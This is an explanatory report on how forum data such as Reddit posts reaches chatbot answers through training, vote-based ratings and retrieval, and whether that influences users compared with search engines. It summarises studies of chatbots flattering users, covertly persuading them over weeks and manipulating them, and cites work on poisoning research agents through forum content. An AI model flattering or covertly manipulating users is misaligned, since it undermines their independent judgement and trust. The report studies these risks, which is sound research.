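# Whether AI chatbots trained on forum data shape what their users believe and do, compared with search engines

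## How forum posts reach a chatbot's answer, and what counts as influence

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write by predicting one word after another. Developers train these models partly on posts from discussion sites such as Reddit. People now ask chatbots many questions that they used to type into a search engine, from which laptop to buy to whether they are in the wrong in a quarrel. A search engine returns links to pages written by other people, whereas a chatbot writes the reply itself, sometimes after looking up forum threads on the subject. Researchers have asked whether these replies change what users believe and do, and how the effect compares with that of a list of links. A separate and harder question is whether the forum posts contribute to any such effect.

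### From a forum post to an answer

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a help page for users, gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". An untrained model's predictions are random. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the right word a little more likely, and repeats this over millions of sentences. A forum post is one more piece of text to predict, and OpenAI confirms that it may train on posts in public forums.

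A single post changes a model's parameters very little, but an opinion or phrase repeated across thousands of threads changes them more. The finished model contains no record of which threads caused the change. OpenAI states that its models don't keep copies of their training text, though it also removes duplicates from that text to lower the risk that a model will repeat some of it.

Outsiders mostly do not know how much forum text goes into commercial models, but open projects publish their figures. *Dolma* (2024) is a training collection of three trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). A little under 3% of it, or 80 billion tokens, comes from 378 million Reddit posts written between 2005 and 2023. Forum text can also be heavily processed before it is used. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose makers released the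 data from every stage, including a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens that follows the main pretraining run. Reddit material makes up 5.9% of that stage, but another model first rewrote the posts and comments, which came from academic subreddits, as multiple-choice questions. This removed the posters' tone but kept some of their claims. In a trial run, adding this material raised the score on a standard knowledge test by 3 points over a run on ordinary web text, which gave the developers a reason to include it that was unrelated to opinions.

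A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers use post-training to turn it into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues first train on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is better, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for producing good answers. Many developers also train a preference model, which predicts which of two answers people will rate higher, and use its scores as the reward. OpenAI collects human feedback from its trainers and employees, from red teamers (testers who try to make a model misbehave) and from users whose settings allow it.

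Forum votes can also serve as ratings. If one reply to a post has 900 upvotes and another has 12, a developer can treat them as a pair in which the first is preferred. A model trained on many such pairs learns what forum voters reward, which may be accuracy, wit, or taking the poster's side. But paid raters have tastes too, so an assistant that flatters its users could have learned to do so without forum votes.

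A post can also arrive much later, through retrieval, when the system looks up documents during the conversation and gives them to the model. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's search feature typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and that a Sources button lists the cited pages. OpenAI also receives Reddit content in real time under a deal it announced with Reddit (OpenAI, 2024). Reddit's own system, Reddit Answers, retrieves and selects users' comments and rewrites them into one response. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) found that first-person language declines sharply in this process.

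Systems differ considerably in how often they look things up. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) ran 4,706 queries through Google's ordinary search and five generative search systems, which retrieve sources and write one answer from them. A version of GPT-4o that could decide whether to search gave a median of zero links, while Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the ordinary results, gave a median of nine. Researchers can count the threads cited after retrieval, but pretraining and ratings leave no citations in the answer, so a user who sees no link to Reddit cannot conclude that Reddit played no part.

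### What a search engine does instead

A search engine ranks pages that already exist. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* describes systems that work out what a query means, find relevant pages, and favour those that show signs of expertise and trustworthiness, such as links from other prominent sites. The ranking can also depend on how easy a page is to use on a phone and on the searcher's location and past searches. Google says it does not design these systems to analyse a page's viewpoint, but the ranking can still unintentionally favour one viewpoint if the pages that prominent sites link to lean the same way.

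The user can then choose which results to open and compare their contents. But Kirsten and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that people rarely look past the first ten results and often not past the first three.

Suppose a tenant's flatmate owes two months' rent, and the tenant wants to know whether to confront him. A search brings up ten or so links, each with a title and a line or two of text. They might include a housing charity's page on joint tenancies, a newspaper advice column and a Reddit thread. The tenant opens the thread. The top comment says to set a deadline in writing. Further down, someone who did that describes how the friendship ended. Both comments have an author and a score, and the tenant can see that they are strangers' opinions about another person's flat. The tenant is not influenced by anything on an unopened second page of results or behind a link left unclicked.

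A chatbot answers the same question with a few paragraphs, advising the tenant that it is fair to raise the matter and suggesting a quiet moment to name the sum, agree a date and confirm it by message. Pretraining on thousands of advice threads may have made this a likely answer. Ratings may explain why the reply opens by telling the tenant that the frustration is understandable. If the system searched, one sentence may draw on the Reddit thread and have a small link after it. The reply probably leaves out the story of the lost friendship, the scores and any sign that commenters disagreed. The advice appears to come only from the assistant, which addresses the tenant as "you". If the tenant writes back that the flatmate has just lost his job, the advice will change to fit, whereas a list of links stays the same until the user types a new query.

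The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes a common worry that people who get a single fluent answer instead of a list of varied sources could end up with narrower or less reliable views. The worry is reasonable, but the single answer may draw on a wider range of sources than the user would have read. In the study by Kirsten and colleagues, more than half of the sites that AI Overviews consulted were absent from the first ten ordinary search results. However, when the researchers waited five minutes and repeated questions that called for "yes", "no" or "neither", up to 27% of the answers changed, so two tenants with the same problem could get opposite advice.

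Search and chat are no longer fully separate products. Google's *AI features and your website* presents AI Overviews as a way to get the gist of a topic and a starting point for exploring links, so someone using Google may read a generated answer before the ranked links, or never reach the links. Researchers who compare chatbots with search therefore have to specify which kind of results page their participants saw.

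### Belief, behaviour and influence

Either system might change the tenant's beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A belief is something the tenant takes to be true, such as that the flatmate could pay and is choosing not to. An attitude is an evaluation, such as that confronting him would be justified. An intention is a plan, such as to confront him on Sunday, and behaviour is what the tenant actually does that day.

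Studies mostly measure beliefs and attitudes, because a questionnaire can capture them within minutes, but there is evidence that behaviour may not follow. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for real petitions in the UK, then recorded what participants thought of the petition and whether they signed it. The conversations changed both, but the models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 conditions of the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, close to zero. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind also measure belief and action separately. They ask participants to rate a belief from 0 to 100, then to make a commitment in principle,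 then to make one that involves money.

Influence here means any change in a user's beliefs or behaviour that the system causes, intended or not. Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion more narrowly, as influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, and treat manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion, which works by bypassing the person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes manipulation, which happens without the target's full awareness, from rational persuasion, which uses honest argument.

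Most influence that starts from forum data would fall outside all of these categories. Unless someone planted the thread for the purpose, nobody at Reddit or OpenAI set out to make the tenant demand a deadline in writing. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) discusses cases like this, in which influence arises from an interaction and no identifiable human intention accounts for it. Experiments that instruct a chatbot to persuade help show how strong the influence could be, but they are a poor guide to how much of it occurs without that instruction.

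### Reading the size of an effect

Researchers report effects in units that are easy to misread, and one experiment includes examples of nearly all of them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied opinions on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. For eight weeks, some participants used an assistant that quietly argued against their view whenever the topic came up naturally. Others had one openly persuasive conversation.

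A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on this study's five-point scale. If opinions follow a bell curve, that shift would move a person from the middle of the group to about 64th place in a hundred. The eight weeks of quiet argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to move a person from 50th place to 51st.

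Percentage points measure the change in the share of people who take a given side. If support for a policy rises from 40% to 45%, it has risen by five percentage points. Velez and colleagues treated one of their questions as a hypothetical ballot and estimated that the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 points and the quiet argument by 1 point, which they could not distinguish from zero. A shift in attitude doesn't convert to percentage points at a fixed rate, because a small shift changes many votes when people are close to switching sides and almost none when they are far from it.

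The 0.034 is also an intention-to-treat effect, which averages over everyone assigned to the arguing assistant, including the 40% who never came across a mention of basic income. To estimate the effect on people the arguments reached, the researchers divided it by the 51-percentage-point increase that assignment produced in the share of people who had at least one such conversation. The result is roughly 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.068 with unrounded figures. This method is sound only if assignment changed attitudes solely through those conversations. The 0.034 estimates what a company would achieve by giving its chatbot such an instruction, while the 0.068 estimates what the conversations do to the people who have them.

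### From one user to a population

A chatbot that sways everyone who discusses a subject with it will hardly change public opinion if almost nobody does. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, borrow a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller, for whom a person must first receive a message and only then can accept it. Adding the time for which the change lasts gives a simple piece of accounting:

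influence on a population = share of people exposed × average effect on those exposed × fraction of the effect that remains

Exposure here means that a user sees the content. Chen and colleagues supply realistic values for the other two terms. Their chatbot moved attitudes on immigration by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and 0.206 points, or about 57% of the effect, remained five weeks later. If conversations of that strength reached 2% of adults, the average adult would have moved by about 0.004 points after five weeks. A much weaker influence that moved attitudes by 0.05 points at first and faded at the same rate would move the average by about 0.014 points if it reached half of all adults, more than three times as much. A slight lean in an answer that millions read could therefore matter more than a very persuasive conversation that few people start. Hackenburg and colleagues found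 only modest differences in the signatures won by eight persuasion strategies, and they suspect that the main bottleneck is getting people to engage at all.

The formula needs care because the people who see a message are seldom a random sample. Velez and colleagues point out that those who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most engaged and the hardest to persuade. Effects in opposite directions also cancel out in an average. That may be acceptable when the subject is an election, but an average is the wrong measure for the tenant, because giving somebody else the opposite advice does not protect the tenant's friendship.

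### Two separate questions

Evidence that chatbots influence their users may not show that forum data is the cause. Suppose a well-run experiment finds that ten minutes with a chatbot changes people's minds about immigration. The researchers told the chatbot to persuade, and it might have argued just as well if its developers had left Reddit out of the training data. Counts of Reddit links in chatbot answers show where some of the material came from, but not whether it changed any reader's beliefs or behavior.

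To show that forum data influences users, researchers must show that it changes a chatbot's answers and that the changed answers affect what people believe or do. The cleanest way to test the first claim would be to train two models that differ only in their forum text, or give one model different threads to read, and compare the answers. Without such a comparison, the answers might instead reflect paid raters' preferences, the developer's instructions, books and news in the training data, or the way the user phrased the question. A model and a forum may even share an opinion simply because most of the public holds it. Outsiders can attempt the training comparison with open models such as Olmo 3, but only the companies that hold the data could run it for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Testing the second claim requires an experiment that randomly assigns different answers to different users.

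## Studies of training data: does forum text shape a model's opinions?

By 2019, OpenAI was using Reddit votes to choose training text. It built WebText, the dataset used to train GPT-2, from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. WebText included the linked pages but not the Reddit discussions about them, so GPT-2 learned mostly from news stories, blogs and other pages rather than from Reddit users' own writing.

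In 2020, OpenAI researchers used the text of Reddit posts in an early project on learning from human feedback. They collected posts whose writers had added a short summary, trained models to summarize the posts, and paid people to choose the better of two summaries. Although the text came from Reddit, these paid raters decided which kinds of summaries the models should be trained to produce.

### How a vote becomes a training signal

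Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used Reddit votes as ratings. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, they built 1.1 million training pairs from a public archive of Reddit. For each post they took two comment threads that were identical except for the last comment, and labelled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as "better". They dropped deleted comments and comments by bots, and kept only about 50 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that they believed had the best data. These included forums for relationship advice, social skills and personal finance, as well as r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. They left out r/AmItheAsshole, where users judge who was at fault in a quarrel, because it overlapped with another of their datasets. Other researchers now use that forum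 to test chatbots for sycophancy.

A preference model reads each thread and gives it a score. Training then applies a penalty that depends on the gap between the two scores:

penalty = ln(1 + e^(score of worse thread − score of better thread))

The penalty is 0.69 if the model scores the two threads equally, 0.13 if it scores the more popular thread two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores that thread two points lower. From a million such pairs, the model learns to give high scores to the kind of comment that voters liked, and an assistant trained on those scores becomes more likely to write answers that resemble popular comments.

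The rule for Reddit ignores the size of the gap between two scores, so a comment with 13 upvotes beats one with 12 just as completely as a comment with 900 would. For Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, Askell and colleagues instead scored each answer by taking the base-2 logarithm of one plus its votes, rounding it, and adding a point if the asker had accepted the answer. Answers with 12 and 13 upvotes would both score 4 and so would not form a pair, unless the asker had accepted one of them.

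In these experiments, Askell and colleagues first trained the preference model on Reddit votes, then on a much smaller set of comparisons for the task they cared about. The first stage helped larger models most when the later set was small. It also worked better when the researchers replaced each ranking with two simpler judgements, that the popular comment was good and the other one bad. They suspect that a model has to partly unlearn a detailed ranking from one source before it can apply a different one. They tested summarisation, sentence completion and ethics questions, so their results show that votes carry useful information about the quality of text. They did not measure whether the model adopted the voters' opinions, and their 2021 research models are not evidence that any version of Claude on sale today learned from Reddit votes.

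### What voters reward

Early comments have more time to be read and collect votes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which researchers released in 2023 with 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, corrects for this by treating a comment as preferred only if it was posted later than the other comment in its pair and still has the higher score. The higher score is then presumably due to something other than extra time to collect votes.

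Even after that correction, the scores still reflect the voters' tastes. A score combines votes cast for different reasons by people who do not have to live with the advice. Strangers lose nothing if the tenant whose flatmate hasn't paid takes a firm line and the friendship ends, whereas a friend of both people might have voted for patience. Subreddits also differ, and a view that is downvoted in one may be heavily upvoted in another. A developer who picks 50 subreddits is therefore also choosing, perhaps without meaning to, which voters' preferences the model will learn.

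### Licences, lawsuits and missing information

Reddit now sells access to its posts. Google pays roughly $60 million a year, according to *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google’s (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal*, an article on the investment site Insider Monkey. Reports in July 2026 suggested that Reddit might not renew the licence because Google turns Reddit's discussions into answers that people read without leaving Google. Ending this licence or Reddit's deal with OpenAI would stop new posts from arriving under that agreement, but would not by itself remove what existing models had already learned.

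Investors care more about these deals than their current size suggests. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reported that Reddit's shares fell 21% after it announced no new data licences with its quarterly results. Sales for the quarter were $805 million, mostly from advertising, so a licence worth $60 million a year, or $15 million a quarter, would make up less than 2% of sales.

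Reddit has also sued companies that it accuses of taking posts without permission. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, describes Reddit's lawsuit alleging that Anthropic used automated access to copy its content and train Claude. Reddit brings five claims under California law, including breach of contract and unfair competition. Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that it was really about copyright. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to state court in San Francisco. She wrote that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but as Rijo points out, her order relies on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic has not yet had to answer, and it decides only which court will hear the case.

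In October 2025 Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and SerpApi, a company that collects Google's search results, alleging that they obtained Reddit posts through Google's results pages (MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026)). A federal judge in Manhattan has largely declined to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt objects that Reddit's users hold the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi was scraping Google, not Reddit.

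Outsiders cannot tell from any of this how much Reddit text went into a particular commercial model, which subreddits it came from, how often the model saw it, or whether the developer used the votes. *OLMo* (2024), which introduced an early model in the open Olmo series, reports that even developers who release their models for download often keep the pretraining data private, and that their documentation lacks detail. If Reddit's share of commercial collections is as small as its share of Dolma, any influence from Reddit users' opinions is diluted by a great deal of other writing. The lawsuits may eventually reveal some of these figures, though companies usually ask courts to keep such material confidential.

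### Training models on partisan forums

Researchers who cannot inspect a commercial model's training data can train an open model further on forum text and see whether its answers change. Feng, Park and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and with RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They prepared six collections of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from Reddit, and the same three from news outlets. For the centrist Reddit collection, they used subreddits that were not about politics. They removed text that a classifier marked as hateful because they wanted to study the effect of ordinary partisan writing. They then continued pretraining a separate copy of each model on each collection.

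The researchers measured the result with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social score and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. Negative social scores are liberal and positive ones are conservative. RoBERTa cannot hold a conversation, so they showed it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "support" with those of words such as "disagree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote short responses, and another model judged whether each response agreed with the statement.

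Training on left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, across the centre of a 20-point scale. This is the clearest published demonstration that forum text can change the opinions a model expresses, but the shift was exceptionally large. Models generally moved towards the political leaning of the text they were trained on, but most of the shifts were small. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's initial leanings are hard to change. They also tried to make RoBERTa more extreme with more partisan text and more passes over it, but its scores stayed well short of either end of the scale.

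Reddit had more effect than news on social values, with an average change of 1.60 points against 0.64. News had more effect on economic values, at 0.90 against 0.61. Feng and colleagues speculate that political arguments on social media focus on social issues, while news outlets report more on the economy. The 1.60 is hard to interpret. If the average ignored direction, a six-point shift in one of the three Reddit collections would by itself bring it to at least 2, so shifts in opposite directions probably cancel out in the reported figure.

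The political text changed the models' answers to a questionnaire, and it also had a modest effect on how well they detected hate speech. After the researchers trained the RoBERTa models for this task, the version trained on left-leaning Reddit text correctly classified 90.0% of examples aimed at LGBTQ+ people, compared with 88.4% for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit text. For examples aimed at white people, the right-leaning version did better, at 86.9% compared with 85.1%.

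This experiment may be weak evidence about chatbots in 2026, because RoBERTa and GPT-2 are tiny by current standards and neither had any post-training. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that critics of the political compass test object to its vague statements and unclear scoring. They also trained each model intensively on one kind of political text, whereas a commercial developer mixes left-wing, right-wing and non-political forums with other text. Their experiment shows that the slant of forum text can affect a model's opinions, but it does not estimate how those opinions would differ if the developer had used no forum text.

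### Political content in open training sets

Another approach is to examine the training data instead of the models. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled the training data of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, chosen because their training sets hardly overlap. They then used two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

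Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set. The ratio ranged from 1.66 in Olmo 3's midtraining data to 6.28 in the example answers used for its post-training. Most documents were politically neutral, including 94% of Olmo 3's main pretraining set, where 3.8% leaned left and 2.2% leaned right. Even in the example answers, which had the highest ratio, only 2.3% leaned left and 0.4% leaned right. When the researchers tested the classifier on news articles, it missed left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

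They then compared the data with the models on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. For each issue, they scored a training set by subtracting the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and dividing by the total. If 300 documents supported a bigger welfare state and 100 opposed it, the score would be (300 − 100) ÷ 400, or 0.5. To score the models, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, varying the wording to make sure a stance did not depend on one phrasing.

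The two sets of scores rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.92 between the original Olmo 3 model and its main pretraining set, and 0.96 after the model had trained on example answers. Pythia was the exception. Its correlation was 0.66, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero with so few issues. Many of Pythia's answers were unusable, which may explain the weaker result.

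It is plausible that the models got their politics from pretraining data as a whole. But the correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each is based on only eight points and the training sets closely resemble one another. The stances in the four pretraining sets had an average correlation of 0.96. If a model correlates at 0.92 with its own data, and that data correlates at 0.96 with another set, the model must correlate at 0.77 or more with the set it never saw. A high correlation therefore cannot show which collection, let alone which website, a model learned a stance from. Ceron and colleagues say that their results do not establish causation.

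The study is even less informative about forums, because it reports one score for each whole training set and doesn't separate Reddit threads from news articles or campaign pages. For example, it lists Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News among Falcon2's training sources, but the documents it analysed came from a different source, a filtered crawl of the web. The correlation was still 0.88. Forums may have pushed Falcon2's opinions in the same direction as the rest of the web, in which case removing them would change little, or they may have had a separate effect that the study could not detect.

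### How later training changes a model's opinions

A lean from pretraining must also persist through post-training to shape the final model's opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested what happens when post-training data contains more of one group's opinions than another's. They took survey questions that most members of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently, and built 11 training sets in which one side's share rose from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They then trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on these sets, using several combinations of standard methods.

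A model whose training examples mostly favoured one side of a question agreed with that side even more often than the examples did. On questions the training had not covered, its answers moved the same way, but by less. Letting the model reason before answering brought its answers closer to the proportions in the data. Liu and colleagues used survey answers, not forum posts, but the result is also relevant to training on forum votes. A pair made from upvotes records only which comment got more, so a narrow preference among voters can look like a clear one before training starts. Training may then exaggerate it further.

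Liu and colleagues also tried to remove the leanings they had created. A second round of training on example answers, split about evenly between the two groups, brought every model back to the middle. Training on pairs of better and worse answers was less effective. An evenly split set of pairs left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers. A lean picked up from forum text might therefore fade or persist depending on the training method the developer uses next. That is an extrapolation, since the leanings in this experiment came from earlier post-training, not pretraining.

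There is more direct evidence that pretraining can have a lasting effect on a model's values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared preference models built on two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The researchers trained one model from each family on the same ratings, asked both "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and compared how they ranked words about agency (achievement and control) and communion (closeness to other people). The two families ranked the words differently. More ratings narrowed the gap, but in some models a striking difference remained after more than 630,000 comparisons. Llama and Gemma differ in far more than their forum data, so the finding supports the general idea that pretraining affects values but doesn't show that Reddit data caused the difference.

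### Experiments that add or remove text

A data ablation compares models that differ only in their training data. *Dolma* used ablations to decide how to clean and select text, training models with 1.2 billion parameters and stopping early to save money.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Reddit. The researchers trained 1,050 models on 25 versions of pretraining data, including the Dolma collection with and without its Reddit portion. The largest models had one billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers trained each version three times from different random starting points, which is useful because chance alone could shift a model's accuracy, with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between runs. But they were testing whether small experiments predict which data makes the best larger model, so they scored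 the models on ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning and did not measure opinions.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) tested the effect of training on encyclopedia text rather than forum text. The researchers trained copies of the open model Qwen3-8B on political material from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. Each copy then debated users of different political views, and the researchers recorded how often it adopted the user's position. The original model and the Wikipedia copy were more receptive to users on the left, while the Grokipedia copy was more receptive to users on the right, especially the radical right. Because only the added text differed, the experiment shows that text written for a general audience can change which people a current model will agree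 with.

An improvement in what a model can predict is weaker evidence that its opinions have changed. *Small edits, large models* (2026) trained one copy of a model on Wikipedia passages about animal welfare and another on unrelated passages. The first copy was 32% better at predicting new animal-welfare text. But a model can get better at predicting an argument without agreeing with it, just as a reader of r/relationship_advice can guess that the top comment will recommend a break-up and still disagree.

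No published study appears to have added or removed forum text in a leading commercial model's training data and then compared the model's opinions. A smaller test is already possible, because Magnusson and colleagues released models trained with and without Reddit, and anyone could ask both versions about politics or personal disputes. If the answers didn't clearly differ, the result would be hard to interpret, since a one-billion-parameter model with no post-training may not express consistent opinions on anything. A clear difference across all three training runs would be the first direct evidence that ordinary forum text, in ordinary proportions, changes a model's answers.

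## Audits of live answers: how forum posts are selected, rewritten and planted

Outsiders can study retrieval more easily than training. In an audit, researchers ask a live product the same questions, often many times, and record the answers and sources. Sometimes they can also compare these with the material the system passed over.

### From a thread to an answer

The most detailed audit of forum text examined Reddit Answers. Goyal and colleagues collected posts from 20 subreddits where people ask for advice or support. Half of the subreddits were large, such as r/relationship_advice, and half were smaller, such as r/auslegal, which covers Australian law. A language model condensed each post into a short question, because Reddit Answers usually refuses long ones. The researchers submitted all 10,000 questions three times, about five hours apart, and downloaded the threads behind the 30,000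 answers. The threads contained 14.68 million comments, so they could compare the comments used in answers with those left out.

Repeating a question often changed the sources. Two runs of the same question returned an identical set of threads 42% of the time for the large subreddits and 25% for the small ones. For large-subreddit questions, the two answers were nearly identical in 90% of cases when the threads matched, but in only one of 8,657 pairs when the threads differed. Almost all of the variation therefore came from the search step, although most pairs of answers remained close in meaning by an automated measure.

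A typical answer combined threads from about seven subreddits. Fewer than one in five threads came from the question's original subreddit, and for questions from small subreddits, about two thirds came from larger ones. An answer about Australian tenancy law could therefore draw partly on threads by people who live under other laws. Goyal and colleagues found that, for 79% of a sample of questions, no retrieved thread matched the question as closely as the original post did. That comparison favours the original post, since the question was a condensed version of it. But Reddit Answers found the original post for only 36% of questions from large subreddits and 43% of those from small ones, and was more likely to find posts with high scores.

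Goyal and colleagues found that a comment's score was the strongest predictor, within a thread, of whether Reddit Answers used it. A rise of one standard deviation in a comment's rank by score multiplied its odds of selection by 2.88, which would raise a 5% chance to about 13%. The typical selected comment outscored 91% of its thread, compared with 45% for the typical comment left out. Selected comments were posted a median of 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest, and 92% were direct replies to the post.

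The style of a comment had smaller effects. Formal writing multiplied the odds by 1.49, which would raise a 5% chance to about 7%, while writing about personal experience multiplied them by 0.79, which would lower it to 4%. Goyal and colleagues also highlight directive language, such as "should" and "must", but Reddit Answers favoured it only slightly, with an odds ratio of 1.07.

Some of this pattern reflects Reddit's voters, who also gave higher scores to formal comments and lower scores to personal ones. A comment's score and position accounted for 37% of the disadvantage of personal writing. The rest might arise because personal stories answer the question less directly, which the researchers could not measure. They tested how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to overturn their main findings on score, formality and personal experience, and the findings held up.

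Reddit Answers then rewrites what it selects. For 1,000 of the questions, Goyal and colleagues compared the answers with the comments they quoted. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but only 0.06% of the answers. When OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 answered the same questions with web search, such words made up 0.3% and 0.9% of their text. The drop is partly desirable, because an assistant that kept the "I" would be describing experiences it never had. But it could write "one commenter lost a friend this way", so that readers know the advice came from one person's experience.

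### How many voices become one

Suppose the tenant whose flatmate owes rent asks Reddit Answers what to do, and the thread it finds also contains a downvoted comment defending the flatmate. The system will probably select the top comment, which recommends a written deadline. It is less likely to select the story of the lost friendship, which is personal and further down the thread, and very unlikely to select the comment defending the flatmate. In the audit, comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those selected.

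The system then repeats this selection in threads from several other subreddits and combines the results into one set of recommendations. Goyal and colleagues call the outcome "evidentiary flattening", because the answer can present one person's experience and a view shared by hundreds of people in the same voice. The answers contained 14% fewer words expressing certainty than the comments and 17% more hedging words, so any impression of consensus must come mainly from leaving out the people who disagreed.

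A person who opens the thread may get a similar impression, since Reddit normally shows well-received comments first. Reddit Answers also quotes comments and links to them, so a careful user can check the original discussion. Goyal and colleagues did not test how users respond, but they cite an experiment in which AI summaries of online discussions changed what readers thought the majority opinion was.

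### How often AI systems cite forums

Reddit Answers draws only on Reddit. For general AI systems, published figures for Reddit's share of citations range from less than 1% to nearly half. One of the best-known figures comes from *The data on Reddit and AI search*, an analysis the marketing firm Profound made with Reddit. It ranked Reddit first of all websites, with 3.11% of more than 4 billion citations between August 2024 and October 2025. Reddit could rank first with such a small share only because the other citations were spread over a great many sites. Profound sells tools that help brands appear in AI answers, and Reddit benefits if companies think its threads determine those answers.

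The highest figures also come from Profound. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Mostly Source Wikipedia; Google AI Overviews Mostly Source Reddit* (2025) reported that Reddit supplied 21% of sources for AI Overviews and 46.7% for Perplexity. In Profound's later table, Reddit's share was only 3.11%, but a different denominator could explain much of the gap. The ten most-cited sites in that table together received 9.93% of citations. If Profound had counted only citations to those ten sites, Reddit's share would have been 31%.

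Academic researchers have used far fewer questions but describe them in detail. Goyal and colleagues recorded the citations that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave for 1,000 of their advice questions. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, examined deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. The researchers counted links to user-generated content on eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) gives two more industry figures for AI Overviews, one from Profound and one from the search analytics company Ahrefs.

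| Source | System | Questions or sample | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profound | Several AI products combined | 300 million answers | Share of citations that go to Reddit | 3.11% |
| Axios, from Profound | Google AI Overviews | September–October 2025 | Share of citations that go to Reddit | 2.3% |
| Axios, from Ahrefs | Google AI Overviews | Answers in a 2025 report | Share of answers that include Reddit | 5.5% |
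| Goyal and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 | 1,000 advice questions | Share of citations that go to Reddit | 0.4% (18 of 4,932) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini Deep Research | 176 questions, mostly about products and services | Share of citations that go to eight user-generated platforms | 12.1% (623 of 5,157) |
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenAI Deep Research | The same 176 questions | Share of citations that go to eight user-generated platforms | 0.4% (3 of 748) |

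Some of these figures are compatible because they measure different things. If an AI Overview has ten links and one goes to Reddit, the whole answer counts towards Reddit's share of answers, but only one of the ten links counts towards its share of citations. The 12.1% for Gemini combines links to Reddit (58% of them), YouTube (32%) and other sites, so about 7% of all Gemini's citations went to Reddit.

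The choice of questions also matters. Zhang and colleagues picked topics on which forum advice is common and manipulation could be profitable, such as cancelling a cable contract or choosing antivirus software. Many of the questions used by Goyal and colleagues concerned health, law or money, and the OpenAI models often cited official sites such as those of the US tax authority and Britain's National Health Service. But the topic cannot be the whole explanation, because all of those questions came from Reddit. The product seems to matter more. On the same 176 questions, the share of citations that went to user-generated pages was about 30 times as high for Gemini's research agent as for OpenAI's.

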